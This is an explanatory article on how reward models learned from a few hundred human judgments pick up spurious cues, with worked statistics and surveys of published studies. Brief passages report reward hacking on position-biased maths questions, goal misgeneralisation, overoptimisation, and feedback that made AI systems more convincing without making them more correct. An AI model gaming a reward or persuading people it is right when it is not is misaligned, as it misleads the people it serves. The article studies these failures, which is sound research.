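# Spurious cues in reward models and embeddings trained on a few hundred human judgments

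## How a reward is learned from a few hundred judgments

A reward model is trained to score an AI system's outputs by how much a person would like them. Engineers use reward models to tune language and image models towards qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as a tone of voice or a style of drawing. General-purpose reward models are trained on tens or hundreds of thousands of judgments. Someone who wants a model tuned to one person's taste usually has only a few hundred, and many different scoring rules can fit so few. Suppose the person approved certain pictures for their composition, and most of those pictures were also blue. A reward model that scores blueness would predict the judgments well, but an image model tuned on it would make blue pictures. Blueness is a *spurious cue*, a property that predicts the judgments but that the person does not want to reward.

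The *generator* is the model that produces the outputs. The *evaluator* is the person whose judgments of those outputs the reward should capture, or a model standing in for that person. A learning algorithm fits a reward to the judgments, and an optimiser then changes the generator so that its outputs score higher. A *small feedback set* means roughly one hundred to one thousand labels, usually from one evaluator or for one task.

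Most later work follows *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The generator was a program that controlled a simulated robot or played an Atari game. A human watched two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and said which was better, typically within three to five seconds. A neural network learned to predict these answers while a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the program to raise the predicted reward, and the human compared new clips as the behaviour changed. Such programs need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so having the human score everything would have been impractical. The human gave feedback on less than 1% of the experience, and the program relied on the learned reward alone for the rest.

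### From comparisons to a score

Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people give them more consistently than absolute scores. The usual unit of feedback is therefore the *preference pair*: two outputs for the same prompt, with a label saying which one the evaluator preferred. To turn pairs into scores, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every output has a hidden score r, and that the evaluator's choice between A and B depends only on the gap between their scores:

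P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The logistic function σ turns any gap into a probability. A gap of zero gives one half, and a large positive gap gives nearly one. In chess, the difference between two players' ratings predicts who wins in much the same way.

Fitting the reward means choosing the weights that make the observed choices most probable. For each pair the algorithm computes a loss, −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and it lowers the average over all pairs. Suppose the evaluator prefers A, and the current reward gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability of the evaluator's choice is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the evaluator had picked B, the loss would have been 1.17. Equal scores give a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693, which is a useful baseline for a reward that has learned nothing. As the gap widens,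 the loss falls at a rate of one minus the predicted probability, which is 0.31 for this pair. At a gap of 4 the rate is only 0.02, so the pair has little further influence on the fit.

The evaluator may also call two outputs equally good. Christiano and colleagues recorded such an answer as half a vote for each, which trains the model to give the two outputs similar scores.

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't determine their absolute level. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the answers to one prompt score 101 and 100, and the answers to another score 1 and 0. Both pairs fit the labels equally well, yet the rejected answer to the first prompt scores 99 points higher than the preferred answer to the second. A learned reward can therefore rank answers to the same prompt perfectly and still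 be useless for comparing answers across prompts.

Most rewards compute their score in two steps. A network first represents the output as an *embedding*, a vector of numbers φ. A *linear head*, a single layer of weights w, then multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, so that r(A) = w·φ(A). If the embedding stays fixed while w is learned, the gap becomes

r(A) − r(B) = w·(φ(A) − φ(B))

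and the Bradley–Terry fit is ordinary logistic regression, without an intercept, on the difference between two embeddings. The equivalence is old. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces the logistic-regression view to 1988 and the idea of ability as a weighted sum of features to 1973.

The regression view also shows how a reward model learns spurious cues. Take an embedding of just two numbers, vividness and length, with φ(A) = (1.0, 0.4), φ(B) = (0.3, 0.2) and weights (1, 0.5). These give the scores 1.2 and 0.4 from before. The difference vector is (0.7, 0.2), and one step of learning adds a small multiple of 0.31 × (0.7, 0.2) to the weights, which raises both. The evaluator may have chosen A purely for its vividness, but the weight on length rises too because A was also a little longer. A later pair in which the shorter text wins would lower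 that weight again, if the feedback set contains one. Real embeddings have far more than two coordinates (Xu and colleagues use one of 4,096 numbers), and each step changes the weight on every coordinate in which the two outputs differ, in proportion to the difference.

### Three ways to build the reward

Fine-tuning the whole network means adding a linear head to a pretrained language model and training all the weights. The head reads the embedding at the last token of the text. *CRISP* (2026), a work on cultural propriety, does this with two models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Because training also changes the embedding, the network can learn new features, but it can also memorise a small feedback set.

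When a linear head is fitted on a frozen embedding, training changes only the head's weights, w. This takes little compute because the embeddings are computed only once, and *Reusing Embeddings* (2025) argues that it is also more stable and easier to reproduce. However, the head can reward only what the embedding already expresses. According to *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), the representation determines what signal a linear head can extract, while the comparisons determine the direction of the reward. In practice, freezing the network can severely limit accuracy. In *OR Else* (2026), a slightly larger head with one hidden layer and about a million weights, trained on 8,000 pairs over a frozen 1-billion-parameter model, ordered only 60–61% of pairs correctly on its training data.

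*HERO* (Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tunes an image generator from about 500 human judgments by training an embedding in which closeness is the score. The evaluator sorts each batch of images into good and bad and picks the best one. A small network learns to place the good images closer to the best image than the bad ones are. The reward for any image is the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the best image, which is 1 if the two point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. There is no list of weights to inspect, and anything the embedding records about the best image can raise the score of later images that share it.

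In all three designs, the *reward representation* is the embedding from which the score comes.

In *FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025), a reward with only 20 trainable weights fit its training labels less closely than a fully fine-tuned reward model but predicted choices on unused questions better. Each weight applied to a named feature, such as humour. One language model proposed the features and another scored answers on them. OpenAI's GPT-4o simulated the evaluators, choosing among four answers to each question on behalf of users with set tastes. With 50 labels per user, the fully fine-tuned model picked the user's favourite 99.6% of the time on training questions and 72.0% on unused ones, compared with 80.6% and 75.3% for the 20-weight reward. In a second task, with 64 labels and three options, accuracy fell from 96.0% on training questions to 63.9% on unused ones for the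 fine-tuned model, and from 75.3% to 69.4% for the 20-weight reward.

The second number in each pair is *held-out accuracy*, the share of unused judgments from the same source that a reward predicts correctly. The small reward clearly overfits less, but its lead on held-out questions is only three to six points. The first task also suits it, because the simulated users differed only in the expertise, detail and tone they liked, which are the kind of preferences 20 named features can capture. A real person's tastes may be harder to capture.

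### Optimising the generator

The simplest way to use a finished reward is *best-of-N selection*, which works without changing the generator's weights. The generator produces N candidates for a prompt, the reward scores them, and the user sees only the top one, so only the candidates' ranking matters.

*Reinforcement learning* changes the generator's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Without a constraint, this can severely damage the generator's other abilities, so training usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, equal to β times the KL divergence from that model.

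KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one distribution of outputs has moved from another. Each output has a ratio, which is its probability under the tuned generator divided by its probability under the original. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the tuned generator's outputs. It is zero if nothing has changed. For a generator with only two possible outputs, going from 50/50 to 90/10 gives 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

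The penalised objective has an exact solution. The ideal tuned generator produces each output with its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. With β = 0.5, a property that adds one point to the score makes an output about 7.4 times as likely as an otherwise equal one, whether or not the evaluator wanted that property.

For best-of-N the standard figure is

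KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

Suppose all possible outputs are ranked by reward, and u is the share that score below a given one. For an ordinary draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of N draws, it has density N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over best-of-N draws, which is ln N + (N − 1) × (average of ln u). The average of ln u is −1/N, so the divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N. This gives 0.64 for four candidates, 1.84 for sixteen and 5.91 for a thousand. The formula does not depend on the reward, so selecting with an excellent reward moves the generator as far as selecting with a worthless one.

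Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is an upper bound and that the true divergence can be much lower. With two equally likely outputs, for example, the divergence cannot exceed ln 2, but the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is close to the true value when the N candidates are unlikely to repeat, which is usually the case for long texts and images.

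KL divergence is the usual measure of *optimisation pressure*, meaning how far somebody has pushed the generator to raise the reward. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained rewards on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and went up to N = 8,192, where the formula gives a KL divergence of 8.0. Enough pressure leads to *overoptimisation*, where the learned reward still rises while the evaluator's real satisfaction falls.

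The two methods can also be combined. Thonet and colleagues repeatedly sampled candidate answers, kept the ones the 20-weight reward scored highest, and trained the generator on them. A language-model judge then rated how well the answers suited the user on a five-point scale. Averaged across their two tasks, the combined method raised this rating by 0.51, compared with 0.22 for best-of-N alone with the same reward.

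### Why anyone works with so few labels

Often the evaluator is one person, and other people's labels can't replace theirs. Xu and colleagues point out that this person must read and compare two responses for each label, so even established users leave short histories. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists the sizes of several general-purpose datasets, including HelpSteer, which has 37,131 samples. At five seconds a judgment, the slow end for Christiano's contractors, one person would need about 52 hours without a break to label that many pairs. Text would usually take longer, since those contractors were comparing two-second clips.

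The need for expert raters also limits the number of labels, since few projects can ask experts for 50,000. According to *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), existing reward models and automatic metrics already beat non-expert raters in many cases, so only the best annotations still improve them. The evaluation benchmark in *ProMedical* (2026) used ten licensed physicians, each with at least five years of practice, and a senior colleague who settled disagreements.

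Sometimes the task is new and there is no existing dataset to reuse. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. In *Preference Transformer* (2023), the same kind of robot learned a double backflip from 300 comparisons. By contrast, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained the general-purpose reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* on 26 million pairs. Language models and earlier reward models had labelled or filtered most of those pairs.

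| Feedback | Evaluator | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers, Xu and colleagues | real users | 25 pairs per user, 12 for a new user |
| Answers and game moves, Thonet and colleagues | GPT-4o as a user | 50 or 64 per user |
| Summaries, Xu and colleagues | real users | 100 or 150 per user |
| Double backflip, *Preference Transformer* | human | 300 |
| Images, Hiranaka and colleagues | human | about 500 |
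| Robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues | human | 700 to 900 |
| HelpSteer | human | 37,131 |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness part) | human | 115,396 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 340,025 |
| Curated pairs, Liu and colleagues | mostly models | 26 million |

The per-user rewards at the top of the table are learned partly from other users' labels, because Xu and colleagues share part of the reward across users. A reward fitted to one evaluator alone can draw only on that evaluator's labels and whatever the pretrained embedding encodes.

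OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins largely to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, that reward tended to score answers with those words above answers to the same problem without them. OpenAI gives no label count for the reward, so the case shows that this kind of error can reach a deployed product, but not that a small feedback set caused it.

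## What makes a cue spurious

Whether a cue is spurious depends on what the evaluator wants, so labels alone are not enough to identify one. The reward behind ChatGPT's goblins was faulty because OpenAI wanted playfulness but not goblins. A company building a fairy-tale app might have wanted both, and then the same scores would have been fine. A definition of a spurious cue therefore needs some way to find out what the evaluator wants.

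### A definition by intervention

Statisticians separate causal from spurious correlations by asking whether changing one variable would change the other. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) uses the example of tides and moonlight. The tide varies with the brightness of the night, but altering the tide would not change the light, because the phase of the moon explains both.

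In feedback, likewise, a property of an output is a spurious cue if it predicts the labels in the feedback set, but changing it while holding the intended features fixed would not change the evaluator's considered judgment. To test blueness, someone could recolour an approved picture without changing its composition and show the evaluator both versions. These form a *counterfactual pair*, two versions of one output that differ only in one chosen property. If the evaluator likes both equally after thinking it over, the reward should not depend on blueness. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) make the same condition a formal assumption in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*.

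Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, gives an example from restaurant reviews. Suppose the reviewers in a dataset like pizza, so "pizza", like "amazing", tends to appear in positive reviews. In "the pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it, so only "pizza" is spurious. If 80% of the pizza reviews are positive and 80% of the sushi reviews are negative, a classifier that uses only the name of the food will be right 80% of the time, but only 20% of the time in a town with the opposite tastes.

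The definition refers to a *considered* judgment because many labels record quick judgments. According to *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), people who judge quickly tend to rely on salient cues such as fluency, and may revise their judgment after reflection or after acting on the answer. For example, an evaluator may choose the bluer picture and later agree that colour should not have mattered.

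Showing evaluators a counterfactual pair is better than asking them for their reasons, because people are often unreliable about why they chose something. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators did not notice when the researchers swapped their preferences.

### Should any single feature predict the label?

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) set a much stricter standard for tasks that test language understanding. They argue that no simple feature, such as the presence of one word, should predict the label on its own. Film reviews that contain "amazing" are usually positive, but the word can be sarcastic or follow a "not", so a competent reader reads the whole sentence. If the word alone predicts the label, a model can score well without understanding anything. A task is a *competency problem* if, for every such feature, the examples that contain it are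 evenly split between the labels.

Real datasets break this condition because people choose what goes into them. Gardner and colleagues model the choice as follows. Someone draws an example from a perfectly balanced source. If the example pairs the feature with an unexpected label, such as "amazing" in a negative review, they throw it away with probability r and draw again. For every positive review with the word, 1 − r negative ones survive, so the positive share is

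1 / (2 − r)

This is one half when r = 0 and two thirds when r = 0.5. The formula does not depend on the size of the dataset, so collecting more examples in the same way does not change the imbalance.

Their test for such features uses two counts: the number of examples n that contain the feature, and the share p̂ of those examples that carry a given label. If p₀ is the share one would expect without any bias, then

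z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

gives the distance between the two shares in standard errors. Gardner and colleagues ran the test on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with three labels (the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither). They had 28,000 words to check, so they applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted rate of false alarms, here 1%, by the number of tests. That puts the threshold at about z = 5. A word that occurs 100 times has to go with one label about 57% of the time to count, against an expected 33%. For a word that occurs 10,000 times, 36% is enough.

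Common words such as "for" and "to" passed the threshold, and a model trained on SNLI had learned such cues. Gardner and colleagues tested the model on single words with no context. For each label, the model's average probability for that label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher on the 50 words with the highest z than on the 50 with the lowest.

This standard is too strict as a definition of spuriousness for preferences. An evaluator who likes humour will usually pick the funnier answer, so humour should predict the labels. The 20-weight reward from the previous section works only if features like this predict the labels. Gardner and colleagues limit their claim to language understanding and accept that "amazing" is a useful feature if the goal is simply to classify reviews accurately.

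In a reply to them, Eisenstein shows that the two standards can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose half of the positive reviews say that a dish "is delicious" and half that it "isn't disappointing", while half of the negative reviews say that it "isn't delicious" and half that it "is disappointing". No single word predicts the label, yet changing any of them reverses the sentiment. A feature can therefore pass Gardner and colleagues' test and still matter a great deal. Eisenstein adds that such perfect balance is extremely rare. Almost every feature in a real dataset will correlate with the label to some degree. Only knowledge of the task can separate the harmful correlations from the rest, and when the task is to predict one person's taste, most of that knowledge is in that person's head.

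The z-test can still produce a list of possible spurious cues to show the evaluator, but it is weak on small feedback sets. If someone checks 100 named properties with the same 1% false-alarm rate, a property that differs within 100 of the pairs would have to favour the preferred output in about 69 of them to be flagged. The test would nearly always miss a cue that really favours the preferred output 60% of the time.

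### Where spurious cues come from

The simplest origin of a spurious cue is coincidence. Among a few hundred pairs, some irrelevant properties will by chance be more common in the preferred outputs than in the rejected ones, and a reward fitted to those pairs cannot distinguish a chance correlation from a meaningful one.

Cues can also come from how the candidates were produced. The clearest evidence is *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, October 2026), which studies an inexpensive way to make preference pairs. A large and a small model from the same family answer every prompt, and the large model's answer is labeled as preferred without anyone judging either one. The large model's answer is usually better, but the model also has habits of its own, and every pair contrasts those habits with the small model's.

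Curci and colleagues work out how well one such habit predicts the label. Let the large model use bullet points in a share p of its answers and the small one in a share q. A classifier that sees only bullet points picks the answer that has them and guesses if both or neither do. It is right with probability p(1 − q) plus half the probability of a tie, which simplifies to

accuracy = ½ + ½ |p − q|

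if one counts the cue in whichever direction works better. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.3, bullet points alone recover 75% of the labels. The number of pairs is again missing from the formula. The gap can also hide: if the large model uses more bullet points than the small one on maths questions and fewer on coding questions, the two may cancel in the overall average, but a network that can tell maths from code can exploit both.

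Hiding which model wrote each answer from the human evaluator weakens the cue but doesn't remove it. Suppose the evaluator prefers the large model's answer 80% of the time, for reasons that have nothing to do with bullet points. The gap of 0.5 is then multiplied by the difference between the two models' win rates, 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the cue's accuracy falls to ½ + ½ × 0.6 × 0.5 = 65%. If the two models won equally often, it would be 50%.

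Curci and colleagues found large differences in length and formatting between models' answers. Answers from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model were longer than those from the 0.6-billion one in 82% of pairs, with a median difference of 510 characters. For two Gemma2 models the figure was 87%. Two pairs of Olmo2 models showed almost no difference in length, but for one of them, a simple classifier using only 11 formatting features distinguished preferred from rejected answers to school maths problems with an AUROC of 83%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. For another pair of models it reached 100%, so a network could have fitted those labels without using any of the maths.

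They then trained several small models on the data with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which tunes the generator directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. All versions of the dataset had the same prompts. The table gives the change in average score over seven benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Trained model | Many generators, ranked by a language-model judge | Single pairs, average of five | Nine generators, ranked by benchmark scores |
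|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

Single pairs did consistently worse than the original data. Using nine generators without a judge recovered part of the loss for three of the four models. The recovery may have been limited partly because the three strongest generators supplied only preferred answers and the three weakest only rejected ones, so their habits still predicted the label.

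This is good evidence that fixed pairs create cues, but weaker evidence that the cues caused the poor results. Curci and colleagues never changed the formatting to see whether performance recovered, and the first column differs from the second in its ranking method as well as its generators. Each training run also went through 1,000 batches of 128 pairs, far more than a small feedback set contains. The formula holds for any number of pairs, so it applies to a few hundred labels, but the size of the damage may not carry over.

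The last source of spurious cues is the evaluator's own judgment. A cue may actually influence evaluators even though they would reject it on reflection. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites earlier findings that people prefer answers that agree with them and overestimate how factual assertive answers are. Hardly anyone who wants accurate answers would say that a confident tone should count as accuracy.

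Chen and colleagues studied 1,396 people who said how much they valued seven qualities in a chatbot's answers, such as factuality and safety, and then rated 29,347 answers, about 21 each. Among answers to the same prompt, ratings correlated with length, formatting and refusal language at least as strongly as with text-based measures of those qualities. People may have been swayed by features they don't care about, but longer answers also often contain more information. The researchers didn't pad or trim answers to separate length from information, so the study can't show how much of the effect participants would not endorse.

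### What more labels would do

Whether more labels will help depends on where the cue came from. Suppose the two outputs differ in some property in 100 pairs, the preferred output has more of it in 60 of them, and someone collects 300 more pairs whose outputs differ in that property.

If the first result was a coincidence, the new pairs should split about 150 to 150. The total would then be about 210 out of 400, or 52.5%, and should move closer to 50% as more labels are added. Fresh labels are a good test for this kind of cue because the new pairs alone should show no effect.

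If the cue came from the candidates, the new pairs should also split about 180 to 120, keeping the total at 60%. More labels would then only strengthen the reward model's reliance on the cue. Changing the candidates does help, for example by pairing two outputs from the same generator so that its typical features appear equally often on both sides.

If the cue sways the evaluator, the share stays at 60% even with new generators, because the bias is in the evaluator's judgments. Only a different kind of judgment would change it, such as slower judgments or direct comparisons of counterfactual pairs. Gardner and colleagues point out that adding annotators can average out biases that differ from person to person, but not biases that people share. Even this partial remedy doesn't work for a reward meant to capture one person's taste, because the other annotators have their own tastes.

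A cue can have more than one origin. For example, a large model may write longer answers than a small one, and the evaluator may also slightly overrate long answers.

### Length, snow and politeness

Length is the standard example of a spurious cue, but sometimes length is part of what makes a response good. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) distinguish a feature's *necessity*, the chance that the label would change if the feature were different, from its *sufficiency*, the chance that adding the feature would produce the label. A director's name has low necessity and low sufficiency for the sentiment of a film review. The word "not" often has high necessity but low sufficiency, because removing it can reverse the meaning, but its presence does not make a text negative.

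For an evaluator who wants thorough explanations, length is like the word "not" in that it matters but doesn't settle the judgment by itself. They would no longer approve of a good explanation if it were cut to one line, but padding a bad one wouldn't make them approve of it. A reward that ignored length completely could therefore also be wrong. Joshi and colleagues found something similar in text classification, where deleting a necessary feature from a model's embedding significantly hurt its performance.

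Defining spurious cues by intervention settles most cases, provided that the intervention changes little besides the cue. Cutting an explanation to one line usually removes steps that the reader needs, so it changes completeness as well as length. Repeating the same points in more words changes little except the length. If the evaluator is indifferent to the padding, length is spurious and the reward should track completeness, but if the evaluator dislikes the padding, brevity is part of their taste.

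People differ in how much an answer's length affects their ratings. In Chen and colleagues' data, length counted for less among people whose written feedback had asked for brevity, even if that feedback was about an earlier conversation, and for more among people who had wanted longer answers. These differences were stable. However, with a median of six conversations per person, Chen and colleagues could estimate each person's weight on length only poorly, so a short history of ratings can't reliably show whether length is a real preference or a spurious cue.

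Many formatting cues depend on context in the same way. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) treats bullet points as deserving a reward only if the content is relevant to the question. To teach a reward model this, the method matches two answers with a question that neither addresses and labels them a tie.

Hiranaka and colleagues had two people separately tune an image generator on the prompt "beautiful mountains viewed from a train window", using 512 judgments each. One preferred green scenery and the other preferred snow. Sample images show both preferences carrying over to a new prompt about a hiker on a hilltop. Hiranaka and colleagues present this as a success, which it was if the evaluators actually wanted green or snowy mountains.

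But a third evaluator might care only about whether the view through the window looks physically possible. If the snowy images happened to get the window right more often, this evaluator's labels could be identical to the snow lover's. Snow would be a real preference for the snow lover and a spurious cue for the third evaluator, and no analysis of the 512 labels could distinguish the two cases. Showing each evaluator the same view with and without snow would distinguish them.

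Even a real preference may hold only in some contexts. Someone who wants snow on mountains may not want it on a beach, and judgments about a single prompt can't reveal that difference. A reward model can therefore correctly favor a feature in one context and wrongly favor it in others.

Whether politeness is a spurious cue depends on what the judge wants. Moya and colleagues list it among the surface attributes that often correlate with preference labels without reflecting quality. For a company tuning a customer-service bot, politeness is plainly an intended feature. But a programmer who wants bugs found may have approved polite reviews only because the more careful model was also the more polite one. One way to test this is to rewrite an approved review bluntly, keeping every finding, and ask the programmer whether it is worse. The programmer may well say it is a little worse, in which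 case the reward should give politeness a small weight. Spuriousness is then a matter of degree, and the error is giving politeness too much weight.

### Failures that look similar

Label noise means the evaluator would sometimes answer the same question differently for no systematic reason. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of chatbot answers again after three days and preferred the same answer as before in 68% of 75 comparisons. They repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better.

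If each judgment departs from a stable preference with probability e, independently of the others, two judgments agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². An agreement of 68% gives e = 0.2, so a reward that captured those preferences perfectly would predict only 80% of the labels. This noise does not systematically favour any property, so it is not itself a spurious cue. But it makes the intended features predict the labels less well, so a coincidental cue can more easily match their accuracy.

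Some inconsistency in labels is systematic, though. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) uses one variable for both human bias and human noise in its causal diagram of preference learning, but the two have different consequences. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) separate random answers from answers that vary with the wording of a question or the order of the options. When they removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Purely random errors would tend to cancel out, so a shift that large suggests that much of the inconsistency was systematic, and a reward model can learn any systematic pattern.

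Ghafouri and colleagues also describe people who answer without having any opinion. The definition by intervention doesn't apply to those answers, because there is no considered judgment to compare the reward with.

A goal is wrongly stated when the evaluator is asked the wrong question. Someone who wants pictures for a bedroom wall might ask for the most striking image in each pair. The labels would correctly answer that question, and a reward that learned to favor striking images would have learned the labels properly. Rewording the question would fix this, but more careful judging would not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such cases goal misspecification. Its example is an experiment where feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, without making the answers more correct. This example is borderline, since one could equally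 say that the evaluators wanted correct answers but were swayed by persuasive ones.

In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent trained with a correct reward still pursues something else. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order. During training it could follow an expert bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow its partner. When Shah and colleagues substituted a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and kept collecting penalties, although it could observe them. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) likewise treats this as a separate problem from a badly specified reward, because it can occur when the reward is perfect.

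In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) produced the same failure in language models. They trained the models on 1,266 multiple-choice maths questions and rewarded only correct answers, but the correct answer was always option A. On new questions with shuffled options, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right. In about 29% of its test answers, it reasoned to the correct number but then picked a wrong option. The same model got 67% right after training on shuffled options. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly avoided the shortcut.

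Tien and colleagues explain that work on goal misgeneralisation assumes the true reward is present throughout training, whereas a reward learned from preferences can itself be wrong. One can often tell these two failures apart by scoring a bad output with the reward. If an unwanted blue picture gets a high score, the reward has learned a spurious cue. If it gets a low score but the generator keeps making blue pictures, the generator has misgeneralised. The check is less clear-cut with DPO, which has no separate reward model. Moya and colleagues use the term *policy misgeneralisation* for cases where a generator learns a spurious cue directly from the preference pairs.

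## Chance correlations when labels are few

Coincidence is the only source of spurious cues that fades as labels are added, so it matters most in a small feedback set. Suppose an evaluator has judged three pairs of pictures, and someone lists 20 yes-or-no properties unrelated to the evaluator's taste, such as whether the picture contains a boat. If exactly one picture in each pair has a given property, there is a one-in-eight chance that it is the preferred picture all three times, and the same chance that it is the rejected one. On average, five of the 20 properties will therefore predict all three labels, whether by their presence or their absence.

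A reward model *overfits* when it matches the labels in its feedback set better than it predicts new ones, because it has learned chance patterns in those pairs along with the evaluator's taste. With 300 pairs, a single irrelevant property has practically no chance of matching every label. But a reward model computes a weighted sum of thousands of numbers, and some choice of weights can match every label even if the evaluator picked each one by flipping a coin.

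### Why a perfect fit proves nothing

With an embedding of two numbers, a linear head can fit any answers to two pairs whose difference vectors are (0.7, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.3). If the evaluator prefers A in the first pair and B in the second, the weights (2.63, −4.21) produce score gaps of +1 and −1, which match both answers. If the evaluator prefers A both times, the weights (0.53, 3.16) produce +1 and +1. Flipping the signs of either set of weights fits the opposite answers, which covers the two remaining cases.

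Each pair gives one equation, w·(φ(A) − φ(B)) = +1 or −1, in which the weights w are the unknowns. With 300 pairs and an embedding of 4,096 numbers, there are 300 equations in 4,096 unknowns. If the difference vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, these equations have a solution for every possible set of labels. A repeated pair breaks this condition, and if the evaluator judges the same two outputs differently the second time, no head can fit both answers. When the condition holds, there are infinitely many solutions, because 3,796 dimensions of the weight vector remain free. For almost any new pair, some of these perfectly fitting heads prefer A and others prefer B.

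Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how many labellings a linear rule can fit when there are fewer features. The short proof in Orhan's *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (2014) adds one point at a time, where each point is a difference vector. If a plane can separate the old points correctly while passing through the new one, a tiny shift puts the new point on either side, so that labelling turns into two. Every other separable labelling turns into just one. Forcing the plane through a given point uses up one dimension, so with n points and d features the counts obey C(n + 1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d − 1). Writing B(m, i) for the number of ways to choose i things from m, the solution is

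C(n, d) = 2 × [B(n − 1, 0) + B(n − 1, 1) + … + B(n − 1, d − 1)]

out of 2^n possible labellings. For 300 pairs, that comes to about 1% of all labellings with 130 features, exactly half with 150, and about 99% with 170. A head that reads only 170 numbers can already fit nearly any set of 300 answers.

A perfect fit also prevents the weights from converging. Once the model ranks every training pair correctly, doubling the weights doubles every gap in reward and lowers the loss further. The loss is 0.31 for a gap of 1, 0.13 for a gap of 2 and 0.02 for a gap of 4. Because the loss has no minimum, the weights keep growing for as long as training continues, and the predicted probabilities approach 1 even for pairs the model may have fitted by chance.

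In *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, Candès and Sur (2018) worked out how many features a linear model needs to separate the labels perfectly in large samples. For coin-flip labels, the threshold is the one Cover found, one feature for every two examples. They proved that fewer features are enough if the labels depend on the features, since a real pattern makes the labels easier to separate. Their proof assumes normally distributed features. Correlations among the features don't change the result, provided that no feature is an exact weighted sum of the others.

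Perfect training accuracy on 300 pairs is not evidence of a real pattern, because a model using a 4,096-number embedding can fit even coin-flip labels perfectly. With 30,000 pairs it would be evidence, since the embedding has only 0.14 features per pair and the model could almost never fit coin-flip labels perfectly.

### The strongest coincidence among 4,096 features

A single feature can also mislead. Suppose that the 4,096 coordinates vary independently and none is related to the evaluator's taste. For each coordinate, we correlate the difference between A and B in every pair with the label, which is +1 if A wins and −1 if B wins. The true correlation is zero, but the sample correlation is roughly an average of 300 random products with mean 0 and variance 1, so its standard deviation is 1/√300, or about 0.058. A correlation more than two standard deviations from zero would be unusual for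 one coordinate, but nearly 190 of the 4,096 should have one. The largest absolute value among 4,096 independent normal values is, on average, about 3.8 standard deviations, so the strongest chance correlation should be about 0.22, either positive or negative.

An intended feature may well be weaker than that. If a yes-or-no property agrees with the evaluator's choice in a share a of the pairs, its correlation with the label is a − (1 − a), or 2a − 1. If an evaluator picks the funnier answer 60% of the time, humour has a correlation of 0.20 with the label. On average, about two of the irrelevant coordinates exceed this. The sample correlation of humour varies by about 0.06 from one feedback set to the next, and the strongest chance correlation exceeds it in roughly six sets out of ten.

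With 30,000 pairs, the standard deviation falls to 0.0058 and the largest chance correlation among the irrelevant features falls to about 0.022. The correlation for humour, the intended feature, stays at 0.20, which is about nine times as large.

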